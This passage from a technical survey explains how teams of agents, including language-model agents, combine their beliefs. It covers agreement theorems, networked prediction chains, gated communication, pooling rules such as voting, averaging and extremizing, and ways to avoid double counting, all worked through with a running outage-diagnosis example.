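*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) shows that this kind of failure cannot happen if the agents' observations are substitutes, meaning that each is no more useful to someone who already knows the other than to someone who doesn't. The two coins are complements, because each is useless alone but reveals the answer to someone who knows the other.

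Worth here means the reduction in expected squared error. Someone who says 50% about a yes-or-no question has a squared error of 1/4. Seeing one coin leaves the error at 1/4, and seeing the second cuts it to zero. In the outage, by contrast, the second log is worth slightly less than the first. For someone who has seen only the alert, reading one log cuts the expected squared error by 0.0135, and reading a second cuts it by a further 0.0125.

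The condition has to hold throughout the conversation, as well as at the start, because each message narrows what the speaker may have seen, and observations that began as substitutes could be complements among the remaining possibilities. Frongillo and colleagues call the full condition rectangle substitutes, where a rectangle is a set of possible observations for one agent combined with a set for the other.

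If the condition holds, any conversation that brings the agents to agreement also brings them close to the full-information answer. If ε is a quarter of the expected squared gap between their beliefs, the expected squared distance of each belief from the full-information answer is at most 10ε^(1/3). If the condition fails slightly, by an amount δ, the bound rises by δ. The guarantee is loose, because ensuring a typical error of at most 10 percentage points would require the two beliefs to match to within about 0.006 points. Once the typical gap exceeds six points, the bound is too weak to rule out any error. Errors in real conversations may be much smaller than this worst case.

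Hidden-profile tasks can easily violate the condition. In the evacuation task, the facts about the river and the dam are each weak evidence against the bridge, but together they rule it out. Leaders who exchanged only probabilities could choose the bridge without sharing either fact. A team can probably save bandwidth by exchanging probabilities when its members have separate but overlapping evidence about the same thing, but it needs to exchange the facts themselves when they matter mainly in combination.

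The saving can be large when probabilities are enough. Frongillo and colleagues write that Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that the number of bits two agents need to exchange to agree depends on how close their estimates must be, not on how much information they have. In one version, each agent sends only "high", "medium" or "low", depending on how its own estimate compares with that of an imaginary outsider who has heard only the conversation. The messages are tiny, but working out the outsider's estimate means considering everything that either agent might have seen.

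### Passing predictions along a network

Few agents could do that calculation. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) studies simpler agents that learn from past cases how much to rely on one another. The agents all try to predict the same number. Each sees only some of the measurements, called features, plus the predictions of the agents that feed into it. It fits the linear formula with the smallest mean squared error on those inputs and passes on only its prediction. Each agent acts once and sends nothing back to earlier agents. The paper compares the results with the best linear formula that uses all the features.

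Agents can see all the features between them and still predict poorly. Suppose the target *y* and the feature *x*₁ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second feature is *x*₂ = *y* − *x*₁. The two features together determine *y* exactly, since *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. But *x*₁ alone gives no information about *y*, so an agent that sees only *x*₁ always predicts 0. That prediction doesn't help the next agent, which sees *x*₂ and ends with a mean squared error of 1/2.

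The result here depends on the order of the agents. If the agent with *x*₂ goes first, it predicts *x*₂/2, and the agent with *x*₁ can double that and add *x*₁ to get a perfect answer. A third agent at the end of the original chain could do the same if it saw *x*₁ again. A feature that is useless at one point in a chain can become useful later, so it helps if the chain goes through the features repeatedly.

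Kearns and colleagues prove that enough repetition always works. Suppose every *M* consecutive agents in a chain see all the features between them. After *D* agents, the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best formula, is at most proportional to *M*/√*D*, given limits on the size of the features and of the best formula's coefficients. The argument goes as follows:

1. Each agent could simply copy the previous prediction, so the error never rises along the chain.
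2. The error can't fall below zero, so a long chain must include a stretch where it hardly falls at all.
3. With least-squares fitting, the expected squared change between two successive predictions equals the drop in error, so the predictions in that stretch hardly change either.
4. Each agent's errors are uncorrelated with the features it sees, since otherwise it would have chosen a better formula. If all the agents in the stretch make nearly the same predictions, their errors are nearly uncorrelated with every feature, and a linear formula can't improve on them much.

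Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues worked out the exact worst-case rate in *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (September 2026). The excess error can stay roughly constant until the chain is about *M*² agents long, then falls in proportion to *M*²/*D*, where *D* is the chain's length. If covering all the features takes 10 agents (*M* = 10), the guarantee may start to help only after about 100. The same rates hold for yes-or-no questions if agents pass on their log-odds.

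This may be less of a problem in practice than it sounds. Bateni and colleagues prove that an error of only about 0.00008 can persist, for a target with a variance of at least 1. The worst case also requires a different problem for each chain length. For any fixed problem, each additional block of *M* agents multiplies the excess error by some factor below 1, although that factor could be close to 1. In experiments with two real datasets, Kearns and colleagues found that chains approached the best formula quickly.

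Adding agents in parallel doesn't make up for a short chain. A network's depth, *D*, is the number of agents on its longest chain. For any *D*, Kearns and colleagues describe a problem that can be solved perfectly using all the features together. If each agent sees only one feature, no network of that depth gets its error below 1/(*D* + 1), however many agents it has. A hub that receives predictions from any number of other agents forms a network with a depth of only 2, so it can be left with an error of 1/3. A central planner that receives only the agents' conclusions can therefore fail for the same reason as a decentralized team.

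*Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation*, a companion paper by Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (September 2026), examines what an engineer could achieve by designing the network. Each agent again sees one feature. If each also hears from only one other agent, then with three or more features no finite chain is sure to match the best formula exactly, even if the engineer knows the problem in advance. If each agent can hear from two others, one fixed network matches the best formula exactly for every problem. With *d* features, the network's depth must be proportional to *d* log *d*, or to *d* if the engineer knows the problem in advance. In both cases, the number of agents has to grow with *d*².

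One agent that received all *d* features could do the same job alone, so networks that pass only predictions make most sense when the features are private or too large to send. These networks also need many past cases with known answers so that each agent can learn how to use its neighbours' predictions. Agents investigating an unusual outage may have no such cases.

### The cost of reporting too often

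An agent that sends a belief also has to decide when to repeat it. *The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated search. The agents in it are simple programs that follow fixed rules, not language models.

Four agents start at the corners of a 50-by-50 grid with one hidden target. Each sees the 25 cells around it and moves one cell per step. An episode lasts up to 200 steps, in which a single agent could inspect at most about 1,000 of the 2,500 cells. The team succeeds if two, three or all four agents reach the target, depending on the setting. Each agent tracks the probability that the target is in each cell, lowers it for cells it has seen are empty, and moves toward the most probable cell.

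Farr and colleagues compared four protocols:

- **Silence.** Agents send nothing.
- **Conclusions.** At every step, each agent sends its most probable cell, along with a measure of its uncertainty. The message takes 7 bytes.
- **Beliefs.** At every step, each agent sends its five most probable cells, their probabilities and its uncertainty, in 35 bytes.
- **Gated beliefs.** The messages are the same, but an agent sends one only when its uncertainty has changed enough since its last message.

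Uncertainty is measured as Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *b*(*c*) ln *b*(*c*), where *b*(*c*) is the agent's probability for cell *c*. *H* is 0 for an agent that is certain and about 7.8 nats for one that considers all 2,500 cells equally likely. The gate opens when *H* has risen or fallen by at least 0.2 nats.

An agent that receives belief messages combines them with its own belief like this:

new *b*(*c*) ∝ *b*(*c*) + Σ *w*ⱼ *m*ⱼ(*c*)

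Here *m*ⱼ(*c*) is the probability that sender *j* reported for the cell, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The weight *w*ⱼ is 1/*H*ⱼ divided by the sum of 1/*H* over all the senders, capped at 0.8. Senders with entropies of 1, 4 and 4 would get weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. More certain senders therefore get more weight, whatever their certainty is based on. Since the weights add up to 1, the agent can give the senders combined about as much weight as its own belief, and without a gate it does so again at every step.

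| Protocol | Success, two must arrive | Success, three must arrive | Success, all must arrive | Messages per episode, two must arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 40.4% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0 |
| Conclusions | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.5% | 1,856 |
| Beliefs | 63.9% | 62.8% | 61.1% | 1,537 |
| Gated beliefs | 73.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 19 |

Sending conclusions did no better than sending nothing when two agents had to reach the target, but it helped a great deal when three or four had to, because it brought the team together. When agents sent conclusions, the success rate was almost the same whether two, three or four had to arrive, which suggests that they usually either all found the target or all missed it. Agents that follow one another search the same ground, so the team loses much of the advantage of having four searchers.

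Sending beliefs raised success to 63.9%, and gating them raised it to 73.4% with over 98% fewer messages. The detailed results for nine combinations of lost and delayed messages average 62.9% and 71.3%, so the gain from gating may be closer to eight points than ten. When they succeeded, gated teams took 93.7 steps on average, compared with 86.4 without gating.

Farr and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call malignant epistemic herding, in which a team fails while its members' beliefs nearly match. They report rates of 99.0% for beliefs sent at every step and 6.2% for gated beliefs. These are shares of failed episodes, not of all episodes, since 63.9% of the ungated episodes succeeded. Herding occurred in about 36% of all episodes without the gate and under 2% with it. The detailed tables give these lower figures, but their captions describe them as shares of failures.

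The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop in which an agent that becomes confident in a wrong cell gets a large weight, pulls its teammates' beliefs toward that cell, and then receives its own view back from them. The sensors in this simulation never make mistakes, so no agent can see false evidence of the target. Any unjustified confidence must come from how agents combine messages, presumably starting from the small random differences in their initial beliefs. The herding rate doesn't directly prove this, because a team whose members shared the same well-founded uncertainty when time ran out would also count as herding.

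Sending fewer messages doesn't seem to improve success by itself. In a test where three agents had to arrive, a gate of 0.05 nats cut messages from 1,605 to 51 per episode, but success went from 62.9% to 61.5%. Raising the gate to 0.35 removed only 30 more messages per episode, leaving 21, and success rose to 75.5%. The benefit probably comes mostly from which messages remain, because a higher gate filters out the small changes that come from ordinary searching and lets through the sharp drop in entropy when an agent finds the target. Farr and colleagues chose 0.2 for their main tests because it gave the least herding, although 0.35 gave more successes.

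They didn't test sending raw observations. The belief messages list the most probable cells, so they leave out most of what an unsuccessful searcher knows, which is where the target isn't. An agent's position determines which 25 cells it can see, so it could convey everything it has just observed in about 2 bytes by sending its coordinates, plus the target's cell if the target is in view. Every agent could then rule out every cell that anyone had searched. Raw observations take a lot of bandwidth when they are days of logs, but in this task they would take less space than a summary of what the agent believes.

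### What should trigger a message

An entropy gate can miss a change in an agent's answer because it measures only how certain the agent is. For example, an outage agent might receive a colleague's log and move from 60% for "network" to 57% for "database". Its entropy would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68 nats, so a gate with a threshold of 0.2 nats would stay shut and the agent wouldn't report its new answer.

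Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, tested a gate that responds to disagreement instead. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

*D*(*b*ᵢ ‖ *b*ⱼ) = Σ *b*ᵢ(*k*) ln(*b*ᵢ(*k*)/*b*ⱼ(*k*))

The divergence is zero when the two beliefs are identical. Agent *i* communicates with agent *j* only if their divergence at the previous step was above a threshold. Kaman's agents are small neural networks trained by trial and error, again not language models. Their beliefs are probabilities over eight categories that the networks learn for themselves. These categories have no fixed meaning, such as a location.

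The main comparison was with IC3Net, an earlier system in which agents learn when to communicate. In one task, agents that see only nearby cells look for a stationary prey. On a 20-by-20 grid with ten agents, the KL gate succeeded 42% of the time at its best threshold, 0.5, compared with 31% for IC3Net. On a 10-by-10 grid with five agents, IC3Net succeeded 88.6% of the time, compared with 84.7% to 87.4% for the KL gate, depending on the threshold. The result on the larger grid also depends on a weak baseline. Kaman's version of IC3Net took an average of 75.3 steps there, while IC3Net's developers had reported 52.4.

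In another task, where three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, the KL gate stayed open at every threshold, so the agents communicated at every step. They still did better than IC3Net at thresholds of 1 and above, but selective communication can't be the reason.

Unlike the entropy gate, the KL gate also requires an agent to know what its colleague believed a moment ago before it can decide whether to send a message. In a decentralized team, the agent would normally learn that from a message. Neither paper tests a simple alternative, in which each agent compares its current belief with the last one it sent, using only its own records. This comparison would detect the outage agent's switch to "database", but the divergence is only about 0.06 nats, far below the threshold of 0.5 that worked best on Kaman's larger grid, so the threshold would have to suit the task.

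## Choosing a rule for combining reports

Each agent needs a pooling rule, a formula that turns several reports into one belief or choice. In the outage, all four agents report a 60% belief in "network", but depending on the rule, the team can end up 84% sure of "network" or 84% sure of the other fault.

Suppose there are *n* agents, and agent *i* gives "network" the probability *p*ᵢ, which corresponds to odds of *o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ). Let *s* be the odds that follow from the shared evidence alone, and *r*ᵢ the likelihood ratio of agent *i*'s private evidence. With equal weights for all agents, the main rules are:

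| Rule | Formula | Outage calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The answer with the most votes | 4 votes to 0 | "Network" |
| Linear average | *p* = (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* | (60% + 60% + 60% + 60%)/4 | 60% network |
| Logarithmic (geometric) average | odds = (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | (81/16)^(1/4) = 3/2 | 60% network |
| Multiplying odds | odds = *o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ | (3/2)⁴ = 81/16 | 84% network |
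| Adding private log likelihood ratios | ln odds = ln *s* + ln *r*₁ + … + ln *r*ₙ | ln 3 + 4 ln ½ = ln(3/16) | 84% database |

Only the last rule gives the full-information answer. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers, so this rule repeats the multiplication that produced that answer.

### How often each rule counts the evidence

Each agent gets odds of 3/2 by multiplying the alert's ratio of 3 by its own log's ratio of 1/2. The correct combined odds are the alert's ratio, counted once, multiplied by each log's ratio.

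| Rule | Times the alert counts | Times each log counts | Odds for "network" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic average | 1 | ¼ | 3 × ½ = 3/2 |
| Multiplying odds | 4 | 1 | 81 × 1/16 = 81/16 |
| Adding private log likelihood ratios | 1 | 1 | 3 × 1/16 = 3/16 |

The logarithmic average gives each report a quarter of the weight. The alert influenced all four reports, so it still counts in full. Each log influenced only one report, so the four logs together count as much as one log. Multiplying the odds gives every report full weight, which is right for the logs but counts the alert four times.

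The linear average doesn't decompose as neatly, but it also returns 60% because all the reports are 60%. Dietrich and List call this property unanimity preservation in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014). It is sensible when all agents have the same evidence. But when they have separate evidence, the group may know more than any member does, so its belief can reasonably differ from one that they all share.

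The linear and logarithmic averages differ when agents report different probabilities. If one agent reports 50% and another reports 99%, the linear average is 74.5% and the logarithmic average is 91%, because near-certainty corresponds to very large odds. Under the logarithmic average, a single agent that reports exactly 0% can rule out a hypothesis, however many others support it.

Dietrich and List prefer the logarithmic average for agents with the same evidence, partly because it gives the same result whether the agents average before or after they both learn a new fact. Suppose two agents give a claim probabilities of 20% and 80%, and both then learn a fact that favours it 4 to 1. The logarithmic average gives 80% in either order, while the linear average gives 80% if they average first and 72% if they update first. But if only one agent learns the fact, the logarithmic average halves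 its effect on the log-odds, while multiplying the odds gives it full effect. Dietrich and List therefore recommend multiplication for agents with separate evidence.

### Taking out the shared starting point

Multiplication works in the outage if the team then removes the extra copies of the alert. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derives the general formula:

group odds = (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)/*s*ⁿ⁻¹

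The numerator contains the shared odds *n* times, so dividing by them *n* − 1 times leaves one copy. In the outage, 81/16 divided by 3³ is 3/16. This is the fifth rule in another form, so it also requires the private evidence to be conditionally independent.

The formula shows why identical reports can mean different things. Suppose two agents with separate evidence both say 70%. If they started at 50%, each found evidence in favour, and together they should be 84% sure. If they started at 70%, neither learned anything useful, and together they should stay at 70%. If they started at 90%, each found evidence against, and together they should be only 38% sure.

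An agent can supply everything the formula needs by reporting its belief before and after seeing its private evidence, such as "75% before my log, 60% after". The other agents then don't have to work out how strong the shared evidence was. But the agent has to know which evidence is shared, and some agents, such as those in HiddenBench, don't know this.

### When voting and averaging work

Majority voting has a better record than the outage suggests. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, describes when it works. Suppose an odd number *N* of agents choose between two answers, and each is independently right with probability *p*. The majority is right with probability

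Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *N*/2,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* agents are right. If *p* is 60%, the majority is right 65% of the time with 3 agents, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. If *p* is above one half, this probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, it approaches zero.

A similar argument applies to averages of numerical estimates. If each estimate is correct on average and has an independent error with variance σ², the average of *N* estimates has variance σ²/*N*. The errors partly cancel because some estimates are too high and others too low. For example, if four agents' estimates of a server's delay are each typically off by 20 milliseconds, their average is typically off by 10 milliseconds.

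Independence is hard to achieve with copies of one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested teams of up to 30 copies of small open-weight models. As a team grows, its vote converges on the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one agent in a team of 30 was right 54.4% of the time, but voting did little better than a single agent. When the agents made rough numerical estimates, averaging cut the error by only about 6%, because most of the error came from biases that all the copies shared.

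When agents differ in accuracy, the more accurate ones should get more weight. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if agents' votes are conditionally independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for an agent that is right with probability *x* is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). An agent that is right 90% of the time should therefore outvote five that are right 60% of the time, but not six. This again adds log likelihood ratios, with the votes as the evidence.

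### Noisy copies and separate pieces

These arguments for voting and averaging apply when agents estimate the same thing from similar evidence and make different mistakes, some of which averaging removes. The outage agents need to combine different pieces of evidence, and their reasoning has no mistakes for averaging to remove.

The difference also explains why Condorcet's theorem doesn't help the agents. Once an agent has seen the alert, it votes for "network" whatever its log contains. Network faults cause 75% of the outages that set off the alert, so each agent is right 75% of the time, well above one half. But all the agents are right or wrong together, so adding more of them doesn't make the majority more accurate. A team that combined the alert with all four logs would be right 81% of the time.

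The agents could vote usefully if each used only its own log. All four would then vote for "database". In general, such votes would depend on separate evidence, as the theorem requires, but the team would still have to add the alert afterwards.

A linear average can't recover the logs either, but it can show that the agents are unsure, which a vote hides. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) average the probabilities reported by three debating models because a vote treats 60% and 99% the same. Their system uses past questions to set a cutoff and asks a human whenever more than one answer remains plausible. After the final round of debate, it flagged 81.9% of the cases in which all three models agreed on a wrong answer. The outage team's average of 60% might similarly prompt someone to check, whereas a vote of four to nil would not.

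### Extremizing

Averages of good forecasts tend to be too cautious. Suppose two agents start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that raises its belief to 80%. The average is 80%, but together, their evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that averages of differing forecasts are generally too close to 50% even when every forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time.

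A common remedy is extremizing, which moves the average away from 50% and toward 0% or 100%. One way is to multiply the average's log-odds by a factor *a* greater than 1. If *a* equals the number of agents, extremizing the logarithmic average is the same as multiplying the agents' odds.

The right factor depends on how much evidence the agents share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed one. A forecaster who sees a coin drawn from the basket land heads should assign a probability of 2/3 to its being the two-headed coin. If two forecasters saw the same flip, their joint probability should still be 2/3, but if they saw separate flips of that coin and both landed heads, it should be 4/5. Their individual reports are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses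 only the reports can be right in both.

Satopää and colleagues also model forecasters who start from 50% and each see part of a pool of evidence. In the model, extremizing an average slightly is more likely to help than to hurt unless everyone has used the same evidence. The average needs more extremizing when there are more forecasters or when they know more, and less when they share sources. But the ideal extremizing factor in a particular case can be any number, even a negative one.

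In the outage it is negative. Extremizing with a factor of √3 would raise the team's belief in "network" from 60% to 67%, which is further from the right answer. A factor of about −4.1 would be needed to reach 84% for "database". The trouble is that extremizing measures each report from 50%, when the agents' shared starting point is 75%. Their reports of 60% are above 50%, but they are below 75%, so the private evidence points toward "database". A better formula measures from the shared starting point:

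group log-odds = ln *s* + *n* × (average log-odds − ln *s*)

This gives 3/16, as before. Ordinary extremizing is safe only if the shared starting point is close to 50% or the private evidence mostly supports what everyone already believed.

Extremizing would still move the logarithmic average toward the full-information answer in 53% of the outages that set off the alert, those in which at most one of the four logs contains a warning. In the other 47%, which include every case where the logs overturn the alert, it would move the average away from that answer. An engineer who tested extremizing only on typical outages might therefore adopt it and get worse answers on hidden profiles.

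Tests on language models have had mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system that averages several runs of a model and then applies a correction of this kind, which raised its accuracy to the level of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), extremizing averaged forecasts by √3 slightly increased the squared error, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Extremizing was tried there because language models tend to hedge toward 50%, which is a different problem from forecasters having separate evidence. The best factor for correcting hedging may be wrong for a team whose members have read different files.

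### Looking for the surprisingly popular answer

Under another rule, each member votes and predicts how the others will vote, and the group chooses the answer that gets more votes than predicted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia is a large and historic city. A minority know the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, so the group chooses it.

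To see why this works, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People know these two figures but aren't sure which situation they are in, so their average prediction of the yes share falls between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so in a large group the actual share is close to 60%. Since this is below the prediction, the answer must be no. Weighting votes by confidence can't always replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with the same votes and the same confidence levels but opposite correct answers.

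In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

The art questions are the most similar to the outage. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so each person leans toward a low price, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once per person. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of professionals said so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

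The rule has shown smaller gains in predicting future events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested it on American football, elections and basketball. Among people who scored well on a football knowledge test, it picked 60.2% of winners, against 59.0% for majority voting. Among all participants, it did slightly worse than voting. In the elections, it correctly predicted 82.7% of races when applied to people who scored well on a political quiz, against 79.6% for voting.

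The rule can't help the outage team if the agents vote on their overall beliefs. Any agent that has seen the alert votes for "network", and all four know this, so they correctly predict a unanimous vote and neither answer is surprisingly popular. If each agent instead votes on its own log, each predicts that about 42% of logs will contain a warning. All four logs contain one, which is more than predicted, so the rule chooses "database".

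But four votes are too few to rely on. Suppose only two of the logs contained warnings. The average prediction would be about 38% and the actual share 50%, so the rule would again choose "database", even though the full evidence would still favour "network", at 70%. Prelec and colleagues' guarantee applies to large groups, in which chance has little effect on the vote.

Ai and colleagues tested the rule on 16 teams of four language models. It beat majority voting for 15 teams when they judged which of two responses people would prefer, for 4 when they predicted whether mothers in India would listen to a health message, and for none on general multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that language models have fewer of the shared biases that the rule corrects.

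The test may also have removed much of the rule's advantage. Ai and colleagues calculated the models' predictions of one another's votes from how often the models had agreed across the whole dataset, after shuffling the order of the answers. They didn't ask the models for predictions on each question. The calculated predictions can't reflect that a particular question has a tempting wrong answer, as the Philadelphia question does. All the models also saw the same question, with no private evidence.

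*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) had three models predict how marks would be distributed, averaged their predictions and chose the most likely mark. It used this variant because three models were too few to compare votes with predictions, as the original rule does. The rule's value for LLM agents with separate evidence is therefore still unknown.

### Matching the rule to the information

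If a team knows the correct answers to enough past cases, it can use them to learn a rule for combining reports. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 language models and used 160 questions to fit weights for combining them. On 94 later questions, the fitted weights beat every standard average and every individual model. A simple weighted formula did about as well as a neural network. Fitted weights can partly correct for overlapping evidence, but only if the overlap stays about the same from case to case.

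| What the agents have | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| The same evidence, with independent errors in judging it | Take a vote if they can only name answers, or an average if they can give numbers |
| Separate evidence and a shared starting point of 50% | Multiply their odds |
| Separate evidence and any other known starting point | Add the private log likelihood ratios to the shared log-odds |
| Overlapping evidence and many similar past cases | Fit the weights or the extremizing factor to those cases |
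| A large group in which common knowledge misleads and a minority knows more | Choose the surprisingly popular answer |
| Facts that matter mainly in combination | Exchange the facts before pooling anything |

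## Avoiding counting the same evidence twice

Adding private log likelihood ratios works only if agents know which evidence is private. That is harder to know once agents relay messages, because an agent's own evidence can come back to it looking like confirmation from another agent.

Suppose agents A and B start at even odds between a network fault and a database fault. A finds a warning that favours "database" 2 to 1, and reports those odds. B has seen nothing, so it multiplies its even odds by A's and also reports 2 to 1. A mistakes this for new evidence and moves to 4 to 1. B hears that and moves to 8 to 1, and A then moves to 32 to 1. A is now 97% sure of a database fault, although the single warning justifies only 67%.

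Neither agent lied or misread anything. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, call this problem rumour propagation or double counting. It is also the suspected cause of the herding in Farr and colleagues' search simulation. Language models can make double counting harder to spot, since B may summarize the warning or build an argument on it before sending it back. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, points out that agent systems often create overlapping evidence by giving one document to several agents or feeding one agent's output to another.

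### Dividing out the common evidence

The standard remedy in sensor fusion is to multiply the two beliefs and divide by what they have in common. Otherwise, the common evidence would count twice. With two agents and two hypotheses, this is Dietrich's formula, except that the common evidence now includes anything the agents have told each other. For a full probability distribution over *x*, the rule is:

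*p*(*x* | all the data) ∝ *p*(*x* | agent 1's data) × *p*(*x* | agent 2's data) / *p*(*x* | data they share)

As before, the private evidence must be conditionally independent.

In the outage, the agents can merge their beliefs one at a time. The first two have odds of 3 to 2 for "network" and share the alert, so their combined odds are 3/2 × 3/2 ÷ 3, or 3 to 4. Adding the third agent gives 3/4 × 3/2 ÷ 3, or 3 to 8, and adding the fourth gives 3 to 16, the full-information answer. Together, these merges multiply four odds of 3 to 2 and divide by 3³, as before.

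The rule also stops A and B from becoming more certain by repeating the same evidence to each other. After A's first message, both know about the 2 to 1 evidence. When B replies with 2 to 1, A calculates 2 × 2 ÷ 2 = 2, so its odds stay at 2 to 1.

Agent A remembers what it told agent B, so it can divide that information out of what B sends back. That record isn't enough if messages can travel in a circle. If A tells B, B tells C, and C tells A, A has no record of any exchange with C and doesn't know that C's message includes information that came from A. A network without loops avoids this problem, but a single broken link then splits the team. Agents can instead track the history of every piece of data, but Funk and colleagues say this can be cumbersome in large networks. Liu, Liao and Ferrari (2020) say in *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* that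 it usually takes a lot of computation.

### When nobody knows the overlap

Julier and Uhlmann proposed a method in 1997, covariance intersection, that doesn't require agents to know how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose two agents estimate the same quantity as μ₁ and μ₂, with variances (expected squared errors) of *P*₁ and *P*₂. Covariance intersection gives a combined estimate μ with variance *P*:

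1/*P* = ω/*P*₁ + (1 − ω)/*P*₂

μ/*P* = ωμ₁/*P*₁ + (1 − ω)μ₂/*P*₂

The weight ω is between 0 and 1, and engineers often choose it to minimize *P*. If the agents' errors were independent, both estimates could have full weight, and the formula would be 1/*P* = 1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₂.

For example, if both estimates have a variance of 4, treating them as independent gives a combined variance of 2, while covariance intersection gives 4. The true variance of their average is 2(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so it is 2 if the errors are independent and 4 if they are identical. Covariance intersection gives the variance for the worst case, so it is never overconfident as long as the agents' own variances are right.

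This caution can discard useful information. A hundred independent estimates, each with a variance of 4, should give a combined variance of 0.04, but covariance intersection still gives 4. When two agents estimate a single quantity and one estimate is more precise, minimizing the combined variance *P* means using only that estimate.

When agents estimate several quantities, a single weight has to apply to all of them. Suppose one agent's estimate of a target's position has a variance of 3 east–west and 1 north–south, and another agent's has variances of 1 and 4. The single weight that minimizes the total variance gives a combined estimate with variances of about 1.6 and 1.5. Funk and colleagues give each direction its own weight, which reduces both variances to 1. This is valid if errors in one direction are independent of errors in the other.

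In a simulation with 16 agents tracking 20 targets, separate weights cut the typical error by 33% and the reported uncertainty by 40% compared with ordinary covariance intersection. When a well-connected agent merged its estimates with those of a remote one using a single weight, it gave its own estimates a weight of 0.87, so the remote agent had little influence on any target. With separate weights, it gave its own estimates only 0.59 to 0.70 for targets that the remote agent heard about earlier, and ignored the remote agent on targets where the remote agent's information was second-hand. Separate weights therefore preserved more local knowledge while still protecting against double counting.

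For probabilities, covariance intersection becomes *p*₁^ω × *p*₂^(1 − ω), rescaled to add up to 1, which is the logarithmic average with adjustable weights. The outage team's four reports are all the same, so it leaves the team at 60% for "network" whatever the weights. It protects a team from false confidence but can't solve a hidden profile.

### The effective number of reports

A team that can estimate how strongly its reports are correlated doesn't have to assume the worst. If each of *k* reports has variance *v* and each pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*. The average of *n* independent reports has variance *v*/*n*. Setting these equal gives the effective number of reports, which is how many independent reports would be as informative:

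*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Ten reports correlated at 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent reports. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of reports can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Bara shows that the formula is exact when errors are normally distributed with equal variances and correlations. Otherwise it is an approximation.

### Shared evidence and shared error

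Reports can be correlated because agents used the same evidence or because they made the same mistakes. For example, two agents investigating an outage might read the same log, or they might read different logs and both misread the time zone. A record of which log each agent read would reveal only the first kind of correlation.

Bara measured both effects with a small language model that read memos about fictional companies. Each memo gave enough figures to work out the company's quarterly revenue but never stated it. The memos were slightly wrong, so even a perfect reader would have made errors. Bara combined the model's estimates into ranges that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

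When Bara treated the reports as independent, a range based on one report contained the truth 94.0% of the time, but a range based on 32 reports on the same memo did so only 26.3% of the time. The reports repeated the memo's error, but the range narrowed as if each were new evidence. With 16 reports, the range contained the truth 92.7% of the time when each report was on a different memo, compared with 40.0% when all were on the same memo.

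Correcting for the shared memo raised the figure for 32 reports to roughly 85%. The rest of the gap came mainly from shared misreadings, since the model's errors in reading a given memo had a correlation of 0.72. Correcting for these as well brought the figure to between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of reports. Bara decided to test this second correction after seeing the first one fall short, but estimated the correlation from separate data. By the formula above, 32 reports would be worth about 2.8 independent ones if they shared only the memo, but the shared misreadings reduce this to 1.2.

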